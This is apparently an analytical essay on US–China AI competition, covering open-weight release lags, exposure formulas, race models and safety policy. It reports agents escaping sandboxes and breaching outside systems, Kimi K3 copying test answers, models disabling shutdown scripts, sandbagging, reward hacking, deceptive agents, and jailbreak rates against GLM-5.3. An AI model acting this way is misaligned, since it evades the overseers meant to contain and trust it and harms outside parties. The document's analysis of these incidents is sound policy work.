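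Z.ai advertised stronger protection for GLM-5.3, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and probably knows best how to protect its own model. But Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

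All of these tests measure how well a model resists clever requests. The bigger problem with open weights is that people who run a model privately can remove its safeguards altogether.

### Calculating defenders' time

A simple formula shows why a few months of lag matter so much. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability and defenders start work on a fix the same day. The fix takes T months to reach everyone who needs it. A comparable open-weight model comes out after L months. Then

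exposure in months = T − L

and there is no exposure if L is longer than T. With a fix that takes 12 months and a lag of 8, people are exposed for 4 months. If the lag shrinks to 5.5 months, the exposure grows to 6.5. Those two lags are the midpoints of UK AISI's older and newer ranges.

The formula treats everyone as unprotected until the last day. In practice some people install a fix within hours and others take a year. If owners protect their systems at a steady pace over T months, the share still unprotected when the open model arrives is (T − L)/T. That share then falls steadily to zero over the next T − L months, so the average system is exposed for

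(T − L)² / 2T months

For a fix that takes 12 months, the average exposure is 0.7 months with the older lag and 1.8 months with the newer one. The newer lag is less than a third shorter, but the average exposure is more than two and a half times as long because two effects multiply. A shorter lag leaves more systems unprotected when the open model arrives and also gives attackers longer to reach them.

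Fixing vulnerabilities faster is as useful as lengthening the delay before dangerous abilities become widely available, and it doesn't require persuading a foreign company. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, took this approach in an open letter in August, warning that hospitals, water treatment plants and other organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

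The formula also assumes that defenders can start at once, but they can do so only if they have access to the closed model or someone with access shares the results. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Chinese users benefit when a US team fixes a browser or operating system that both countries use, but Chinese companies have to find the flaws in software used only in China themselves. If those companies can't start until an equally capable open-weight model comes out, they are exposed for all T months, however long the lag is. Restricting a model to trusted US partners therefore protects people in the US better than people in China.

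### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies had already told the US government, and they are keeping their methods and the exact dates secret.

The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither they nor the government have named the affected standards. The public also doesn't know whether the attacks break these standards or only make them somewhat weaker than people thought. Without these details, rumours spread that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

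These weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they can't be patched like ordinary software flaws, and the remedy is to switch to different cryptography. NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, already provide replacements. They use different mathematics, and the two companies say the new weaknesses don't affect them. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency advised switching immediately. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster switch but set no common deadline.

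Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Before the announcement, US and British authorities were aiming for the start of 2031, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic and OpenAI Move AI Safeguard Migration* (2026). The table applies the formula to both dates, counting from 5 December because the date of discovery is secret.

| Who switches, and by when | T | Exposure if L is 4 months | If L is 7 months | If L is 12 months |
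| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, by the end of June 2027 | 7 months | 3 months | None | None |
| Organisations that take until the start of 2031 | 49 months | 45 months | 42 months | 37 months |

The two companies could finish before an open-weight model can find the same weaknesses, or shortly after. An organisation that keeps to the 2031 goal would be exposed for three years or more under any of these lags. For most of the internet, then, how quickly organisations switch matters far more than whether Chinese models are four months behind or twelve.

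These figures are only illustrations, because the right value of L is unknown. The lags of four to seven months come from hacking tests, and finding a new weakness in well-studied mathematics is a different skill. UK AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. The true L is probably longer, because the usual lag starts from a model's launch and the companies made these discoveries with models they hadn't released. But part of that time passed before the announcement, and rivals now know there is something to find, which makes searching more worthwhile.

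If the weaknesses affect encryption, messages sent before anyone has an attack could also be exposed, because a spy agency can record them now and read them once it learns how to break the encryption. Switching to new encryption in 2027 would protect only messages sent after the switch. A government that expects its rival to have a similar model within a year has a strong reason to switch its most sensitive traffic first.

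Two discoveries that Anthropic announced in July had much milder consequences. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. Finding a weakness before anyone adopts a scheme makes T zero, which is the best argument for letting AI companies do this kind of research.

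The companies argued similarly against restricting such work in December, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs". They have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, but their point fits the evidence on lags. If a Chinese or open-weight model will be able to find the same weaknesses within a year or so, stopping US research would mostly deprive defenders of advance warning. The argument holds only as long as the companies can keep the methods secret.

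The post-quantum standards may also need replacing. Johnson reports that Anthropic has separately described theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, which is part of the planned switch. The findings aren't serious enough to stop its use, and the companies say the findings are unrelated to the secret ones. Even so, organisations would do well to build systems that let them replace the cryptography quickly again, which would also reduce T for the next discovery.

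### Arguments for and against open weights

Supporters of open weights point out that defenders use these models too. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai rated 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium to high severity and said some were about 40 years old. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI's models tried to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight them off. A hospital or bank can also run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending a list of its weaknesses to another company.

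These benefits are large, especially for organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI don't choose as partners. But after finding a flaw, defenders still have to write a repair, test it and get millions of users to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that one victim hasn't repaired. Open models speed up the search for flaws equally for both sides, so they help defenders most where repairs are quick, as with a browser that updates itself, and least where equipment runs for decades without changes.

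By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks this weakens the argument for banning them. The lack of reported attacks does count against the most dramatic predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators can't ask a developer for records of what a downloaded model did.

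Attackers also don't need the newest model. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committee wants tougher rules on Chinese AI, so it has reason to stress such cases. It is hard to say how much difference the model made without knowing what the attacker could have done with older tools.

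Closed models can be misused too. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable than others to simulated abuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic warned at the time that AI was already enabling cybercrime. So banning open weights wouldn't end misuse. But the developer of a closed model can act against a criminal customer, and the test results suggest that harmful help is harder to get from the best closed models.

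Some Chinese developers are becoming more careful about what they release. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks of extra safety tests. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If the best Chinese models became closed, L would grow, but the models already online would stay there. Other restrictions have little to do with safety. For example, new licences from Chinese developers require some large businesses to negotiate separate terms, but criminals can ignore them.

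The Chinese government has reasons of its own to want more caution. Many Chinese browsers use the same V8 code that ExploitBench tests, and an attacker can aim a downloaded Chinese model at a Chinese bank as easily as at a Korean one. But open weights also help China win users abroad and make up for its shortage of chips, so Beijing would have to weigh these advantages against the danger at home.

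Delaying the release of open weights until a fix is in place would keep most of their benefits, since researchers and businesses would still get the model. Each month of delay would shorten the period of exposure by a month. Z.ai's two-week delay was too short to make much difference, and a longer one would work only if Moonshot, DeepSeek and every other company with a comparable model waited too. The first company to publish would make the others' delays ineffective and would probably win customers.

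## Loss of control: what a second country at the same level adds

Holding back open weights does not prevent a model from causing harm while its own developer is testing or using it, and that harm can occur in another country. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Australia said an OpenAI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) had breached a government health portal. Australians had to rely on the precautions taken by OpenAI, which is based in California.

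The United States and China rely on each other's precautions in the same way. On a trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren argued that AI presents risks "neither country can manage alone" (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could also mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a US power company by accident, US officials might have only hours to decide whether Beijing had ordered it.

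### Adding up the developers

Suppose each developer of a very capable system has a chance p of a serious failure over some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of n developers has one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer has a 5% chance of a serious failure (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), the chance of at least one failure is 9.75% with two developers (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) and 26.5% with six.

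One developer acting alone can remove only part of the total risk. By the same arithmetic, if one of two developers cuts its risk from 5% to 1%, the total falls from 9.75% to about 6%. Cutting it to zero would still leave the other developer's 5%. If each cuts its risk to 1%, the total falls to about 2%.

How much risk China adds depends on how many US companies are already at the same level. The three US companies at the top have a combined risk of 14.3%. One Chinese company with the same risk as each of them raises the total to 18.5%, and three raise it to 26.5%. A fourth US company would add as much risk as the first Chinese one, but the US government could impose the same safety rules on all four US companies, whereas no government can impose them on companies in both countries.

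Open weights make it harder to count the actors who could lose control of an AI system. Anyone who downloads a model can run agents on it, and some of those people will be careless. The count is then closer to the number of people running capable agents than to the number of companies training models.

### When failures have the same cause

The formula assumes that developers fail independently of one another. If they would all fail for the same reason or not at all, the chance stays at 5% whether there are two developers or six. The truth is probably somewhere in between. The middle row of the table assumes that about half of each developer's risk comes from a single cause that would affect them all at once.

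| Where each developer's 5% comes from | One developer | Two | Six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate causes | 5% | 9.75% | 26.5% |
| Half from a shared cause | 5% | 7.4% | 16.6% |
| Entirely from a shared cause | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The bottom row shouldn't reassure anyone much, even though it looks safest. The average number of failures is the same in every row. When the causes are fully shared, if one developer fails, all six do, so nobody with a working system is left to help.

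One reason to expect shared causes is that developers in both countries train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. An agent can learn to earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Moonshot's engineers wrote in their July technical report on Kimi K3 that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may cheat in this way, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). In early experiments, their agents' unexpected actions had crashed the underlying system several times. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a US safety group, told Reuters that agents built on Chinese models show "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems".

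Distillation could add to the overlap. A model trained on another model's answers may pick up bad behavior along with the skills, for example if some of those answers contained faked results and nobody filtered them out. It is unclear how often this happens between US and Chinese models.

Knowledge about failures can also spread, which lowers the risk. For example, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance for Chinese developers from the Chinese standards committee TC260, describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, did worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. TC260 credits these cases to industry reports, and several resemble incidents that US companies had disclosed. Chinese developers can now prepare for those failures without having them first. If such warnings cut a second developer's risk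 from 5% to 2%, the total risk for two developers is 6.9% instead of 9.75%.

A shorter lag gives Chinese developers less time to learn from US companies' accidents. A developer that is a year behind can read about an accident before training a comparable model. One that is four to eight months behind may not learn of it in time, because US companies have taken months to find and report some of their incidents.

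A second country's models can also help people respond to an incident. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted US models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The formula leaves out this benefit, so it somewhat overstates how much an extra developer adds to the danger.

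### The incidents of 2026

Before 2026, most evidence of models acting outside their instructions came from laboratory experiments. Then, in the summer of 2026, four US companies reported or confirmed that their models had gone beyond the limits of a test and reached real systems. The table draws on 每日经济新闻, AsiaOne and, for Google, The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The fake tip comes from The Straits Times' report on Tencent, *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026).

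| Company | System | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and other outside systems |
| OpenAI | An agent | Breached an Australian government health portal |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Entered three companies' real systems after testers had told the models they had no internet access |
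| Anthropic | An agent | Submitted a fake tip about a homicide |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Used a security flaw in an outside service to reach the internet during a test |
| Google | Gemini | Entered three companies' systems |

More cases followed once OpenAI began publishing incident reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first batch under the company's new disclosure framework, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the newest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

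None of these incidents was a catastrophe. Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents involved unreleased models, or models whose safety limits testers had lowered. The agents were mostly pursuing tasks that people had given them, by means nobody had approved, which is very different from trying to escape permanently. Still, each of these companies wrongly believed it had contained its models, and some took months to discover the mistake.

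For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the US evaluation group METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own companies. No Chinese developer took part. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. Cheating was involved in 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks. Monitoring systems caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in staged scenarios.

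### What outsiders have found in Chinese models

The best-known Chinese case is much milder. In August 2026, the US company Frontier Security tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model off the internet. The sandbox blocked most websites but left a few open for software updates, including GitHub, where programmers share code. Kimi K3 probed the network, found that it could reach GitHub, then downloaded the test's files and read the answers.

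Frontier Security and UK AISI disagree about who was at fault. Frontier Security used Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, and said it had kept the default settings. A UK AISI spokesperson called the company's account "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said it had configured the software wrongly. Both could be partly right, since somebody left a route open and the model used it to avoid doing the task. Moonshot declined to comment.

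The incident is evidence that Chinese models also look for shortcuts around a test. It doesn't support the claim by Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, that the missing guardrails made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model", reported in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Copying public files from an open website takes no hacking skill, and Kimi K3 attacked nobody. When UK AISI and CAISI measured its hacking ability directly, they found it well behind the best US models.

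Reuters reviewed more than 200 research papers and technical reports and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. In one experiment, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents compete for a simulated business contract. Agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about what they could do, and lied more when the researchers told them to try again. In another study, agents hid a failure by inventing results and files.

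Many of the researchers designed their experiments to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often this behaviour occurs in normal use. Reuters also found no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had escaped to the wider internet by themselves or evaded shutdown.

Two weeks after that review, Tencent acknowledged a real incident, apparently the first major Chinese company to do so. The research group Swarmchasers had reported that agents on servers it linked to Tencent made 2,818 attempts to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, between 28 September and 8 October. The information was harmless, such as which entrances people commonly use at zoos and museums. But after Amap blocked their routine requests, the agents sent them through other websites and used access keys they found in public code. Most attempts failed. Tencent said it had been using the agents to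 evaluate other companies' models, that its own Hunyuan models were not involved, and that it would tighten its controls.

### Why few reports don't mean few incidents

OpenAI alone had published 19 cases by mid-October, while Tencent's acknowledgement was the first from any major Chinese company. These counts don't show that Chinese models misbehave less, because the public hears about an incident only if somebody notices it and reports it. Suppose two countries each have 20 incidents, and companies in each notice half of them. If companies in one country report 80% of what they notice and those in the other report 10%, the public hears of eight incidents in the first country and one in the second.

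The chances that an incident is reported do seem to differ this much. Outsiders, not the companies, made the Kimi K3 and Tencent cases public. Chinese companies have faced less public scrutiny than US ones, and their employees have not spoken out in the same way. Chinese rules require companies to report AI incidents to the authorities, not to the public. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether China has had a case like the Hugging Face one, because "incidents might not be publicly reported".

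China could also have fewer serious incidents because its models are less capable. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to advance further before they face the risks that worry US companies. This is plausible for break-ins that require great hacking skill, but the difference would then last only as long as Chinese models lag behind. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, also notes that Chinese companies have been putting significantly more resources into agents. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper that calls agent behaviour potentially "untrustworthy".

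### Safety practice in the United States

The leading US developers publish frontier safety policies, in which they commit in advance to test their models for dangerous abilities and to apply stricter protections once a model crosses a set threshold. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that state law now backs some of these commitments. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow such a policy, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline. Both laws cover models that evade their developers' control. There is no comprehensive federal law.

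Anthropic also publishes its own estimates of how dangerous its models are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic has METR review such reports. After reviewing the February 2026 report's section on AI that automates research, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

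METR was much more critical in October, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

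If the main protection against losing control of AI models is their limited ability, that protection weakens with every new model. It would also weaken in China a few months later, when Chinese developers reached the same level. That would leave little time to develop better protections between the first dangerous US model and the first Chinese one.

### Safety practice in China

China's rules are stricter than America's in one respect. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services able to influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A national standard from April 2025 explains how to test for 31 kinds of risk. But these rules mostly concern what a model may say. The assessment covers matters such as "core socialist values", discrimination and individual rights, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation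 mainly targets content and security rather than catastrophes. A model could probably pass without anyone checking whether it can copy itself to another server.

The closest Chinese counterpart to a US safety policy is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. It covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines", where a developer should add protections and oversight before going on, and "red lines", where the developer should consider stopping development or release. Developers are supposed to estimate a model's abilities before training it, test them before release and keep monitoring afterwards. The framework names specific tests for whether a model would make harmful biological agents easier to obtain. The two organisations wrote it as a voluntary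 example for companies to follow.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also committed in December 2024 to assess the safety of models before release and to keep testing them. Five more companies signed an updated version of the commitments in July 2025.

Published results are harder to find. Zhang and colleagues mention only one company, DeepSeek, as having tested its own models for frontier risks. It reportedly looked at hacking and self-replication but released no results. A promise to test is worth little to another country that never sees the results. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, US and British officials can download the model and test it themselves. But they can't see how a Chinese company uses its agents internally, and several of the US incidents began with internal use.

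We can't say whether US or Chinese developers are more likely to have a serious failure. The US companies run more capable models and have had worse known incidents. The Chinese companies disclose less about their tests, and far fewer outsiders have examined how they supervise their agents.

### How seriously Beijing takes the danger

Chinese authorities have become more direct about loss of control. In its first framework, in September 2024, TC260 said nobody could rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. In the second version, a year later, it added a sudden leap in intelligence to that scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw the second version as showing growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open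 models.

The third version came out on 14 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In that version, TC260 says AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should be alert to the possibility that this will exceed their ability to control it.

Senior Chinese officials have also addressed the subject. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In May 2026, the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Wang Lihong, an official at the regulator, said in September that escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control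 risks".

There is also good evidence on the other side. TC260's framework is guidance rather than law, and it calls promoting innovation the first priority. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Beijing has dismissed some US warnings as "fearmongering". When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that frontier development slow down worldwide, the analyst Lian Jye Su said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Huawei's Xu said Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks".

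Beijing's refusal to slow down on US terms is weak evidence that it doesn't take loss of control seriously. A government can believe in the danger and still suspect that a rival's proposal is meant to hold it back, especially when that rival also restricts its access to chips. Beijing's demands on its own companies are better evidence of what it believes. It wants them to be able to stop a misbehaving agent, but hasn't asked them to delay a more capable one. This is consistent with a view that the danger is real but manageable, or still some way off.

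### How seriously Washington takes it

The US record is just as mixed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected to exchange methods with China for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to Kelly and colleagues, administration officials also have a standing effort to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems. In August, after the first escapes, 29 members of the House of Representatives demanded an explanation from OpenAI, 22 wrote to Anthropic, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked three companies to pause work on new models.

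President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. Like Beijing, his administration has been willing to talk about keeping AI under human control but not to slow AI development to achieve that.

Each government can also justify this by pointing to the other. If US officials think Beijing doesn't believe in loss of control, they will expect it to ignore any limit, and Chinese officials can reason the same way when Trump rejects guardrails. If both governments are in fact worried, misjudging each other like this would be harmful. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that Western observers already underestimate how far China has got with AI that improves AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

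### Is misuse the more realistic common concern?

Many people who want the two countries to cooperate would start with misuse instead. In May 2026, Bessent said the two governments planned to use their AI talks to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. Xiao calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and wants to work on narrow problems where the risks are clearly shared, including the spread of hacking and biological attack skills to such groups. Both governments can fear a terrorist with a capable model without believing in rogue AI or admitting that their own companies are the problem.

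China's security officials also seem to worry more immediately about attacks that use AI than about AI acting on its own. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that advanced US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

But misuse has its own difficulty, because limiting who can get powerful models means limiting open weights, and most leading open-weight models are Chinese. Beijing would give up a commercial advantage while OpenAI and Anthropic carried on much as before. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who supports cooperation on cyberattacks and loss of control, warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models.

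Some measures against loss of control would divide the burden more evenly. Both countries' companies need test environments that agents can't escape, monitors that detect when an agent goes outside its task, and a reliable way to stop it. Either side could share what went wrong in an escape without giving up its business model, though companies would have to remove details that could help a competitor or an attacker.

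The incidents of 2026 have made that kind of cooperation easier to argue for. In May, Bessent talked about keeping models away from non-state actors. By November, after the escapes, he was also talking about human control and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The two governments may find it easier to act together on accidents, although they still find it easier to agree about the danger of misuse.

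## Whether a close race makes developers less careful

Neither the US nor China has slowed AI development for the sake of safety, and each can cite the other's progress as the reason. If rivals think this way, developers are likely to take more risks as the gap between the two countries shrinks. In mathematical models of such races built by economists and political scientists, a close race is usually more dangerous, but sometimes it is safer, because a hostile follower can have the strongest reason to take risks when it is slightly behind.

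### The basic model

The best-known model appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. With probability s, the winner's AI works as intended. With probability 1 − s, it causes a disaster for everyone.

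A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. Or the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. It cuts corners if

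s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

If the leader chose more safety than Δ/e, the follower would overtake it. The leader has no reason to choose less, since it wins at Δ/e anyway. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, if the leader chose a safety of 0.8, the follower could win with a safety just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, compared with 0.4 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.6, where the follower gains nothing by lowering its own safety to win, and the chance of disaster is 40%. With a lead of only 0.05, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. The table gives the chance of disaster for other combinations of enmity and lead.

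| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 80% |

The chance of disaster depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.05 and an enmity of 0.5, either change cuts the chance of disaster from 90% to 80%. A policy that doubled both the lead and the follower's enmity would leave the risk unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

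These percentages are not forecasts. The model measures a lead, Δ, by how much safety the leader could add before losing it. Nobody knows how to convert that into months, so the lag of four to eight months between Chinese and US models could correspond to a large Δ or a tiny one.

### Knowing how close the race is

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more. They compared three situations: no team knows any ability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The model draws abilities at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means that ability matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

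| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to cut corners, since it might win anyway. If teams know only their own abilities, the weak ones cut corners, but a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. If all abilities are public, even two very strong teams cut corners when they are close. Close races between strong teams are more common than races in which every team is weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity is high. The bottom row shows that public knowledge can be safer when enmity and μ are both low.

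Public rankings and downloadable weights bring the United States and China fairly close to full knowledge of each other's AI models, except for those that companies keep internal.

### How much luck there is

In this model the highest score always wins, so two equally able teams are driven to no safety at all. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the lower score win sometimes:

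chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here d is a country's lead in score and m is the race's decisiveness. Arena uses the same type of curve to turn ratings into votes. With a lead of 0.1, a country wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 73% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins and s equals Δ/e, which confirms the earlier result.

Solving these equations for two countries with an enmity of 0.5 and public abilities gives the following chances of disaster:

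| Lead in ability | m = 5 | m = 10 | Highest score always wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 59% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 41% | 40% |

A closer race is more dangerous in every column, but how much more depends on luck. Shrinking the lead from 0.3 to 0.05 adds 50 percentage points to the risk when the highest score always wins, but only about 10 when m is 5. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a developer's chance of winning, so even close rivals remain fairly careful.

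Luck also affects whether public or private knowledge is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when m is low, public knowledge is safer, because a country that sees it is far behind stops competing. In one of their examples, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once m passes about 6.

The paper uses the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the US and British governments were much surer that the effort would succeed. Spending rose steeply, and the United States went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere.

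Nobody has measured m for AI. More computing power brings fairly predictable gains, which suggests that m is high, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built good models with far fewer chips, which suggests that it is lower. If AI research becomes more predictable as it nears some decisive ability, the same lead will protect less than it does now.

### When catching up makes the follower safer

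*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that gradually learn about a dangerous technology and each choose when to deploy it. A country can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. In one example, deploying the most powerful version causes a disaster 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the next most powerful.

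A follower that deploys early has to use the most powerful version it can build, with a risk of 11%. Once it has learned as much as the leader, it can get the same performance from a version it has mastered, with a risk of 1%. Catching up therefore makes a follower safer if it would have deployed early while behind.

Whether a follower gambles depends on how much it hates losing and on whether its inferior technology has a real chance of winning.

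| Enmity | Follower's position | What the follower does | Effect of catching up on risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Any | Waits until the technology is safe | None |
| Moderate | Behind | Waits until it catches up | Raises it |
| High | Too far behind to win | Waits | Raises it |
| High | Behind but capable | Deploys early | Lowers it |

These results hold only for some combinations of risk and speed of progress, but they explain why a distant follower isn't always the safest. A follower is most likely to gamble when it is hostile, clearly behind, and still able to win. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

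China is behind but capable. In this model, convergence could make its government or companies more careful if they would see a US victory as nearly catastrophic, but it would make the race more dangerous if they are only moderately hostile.

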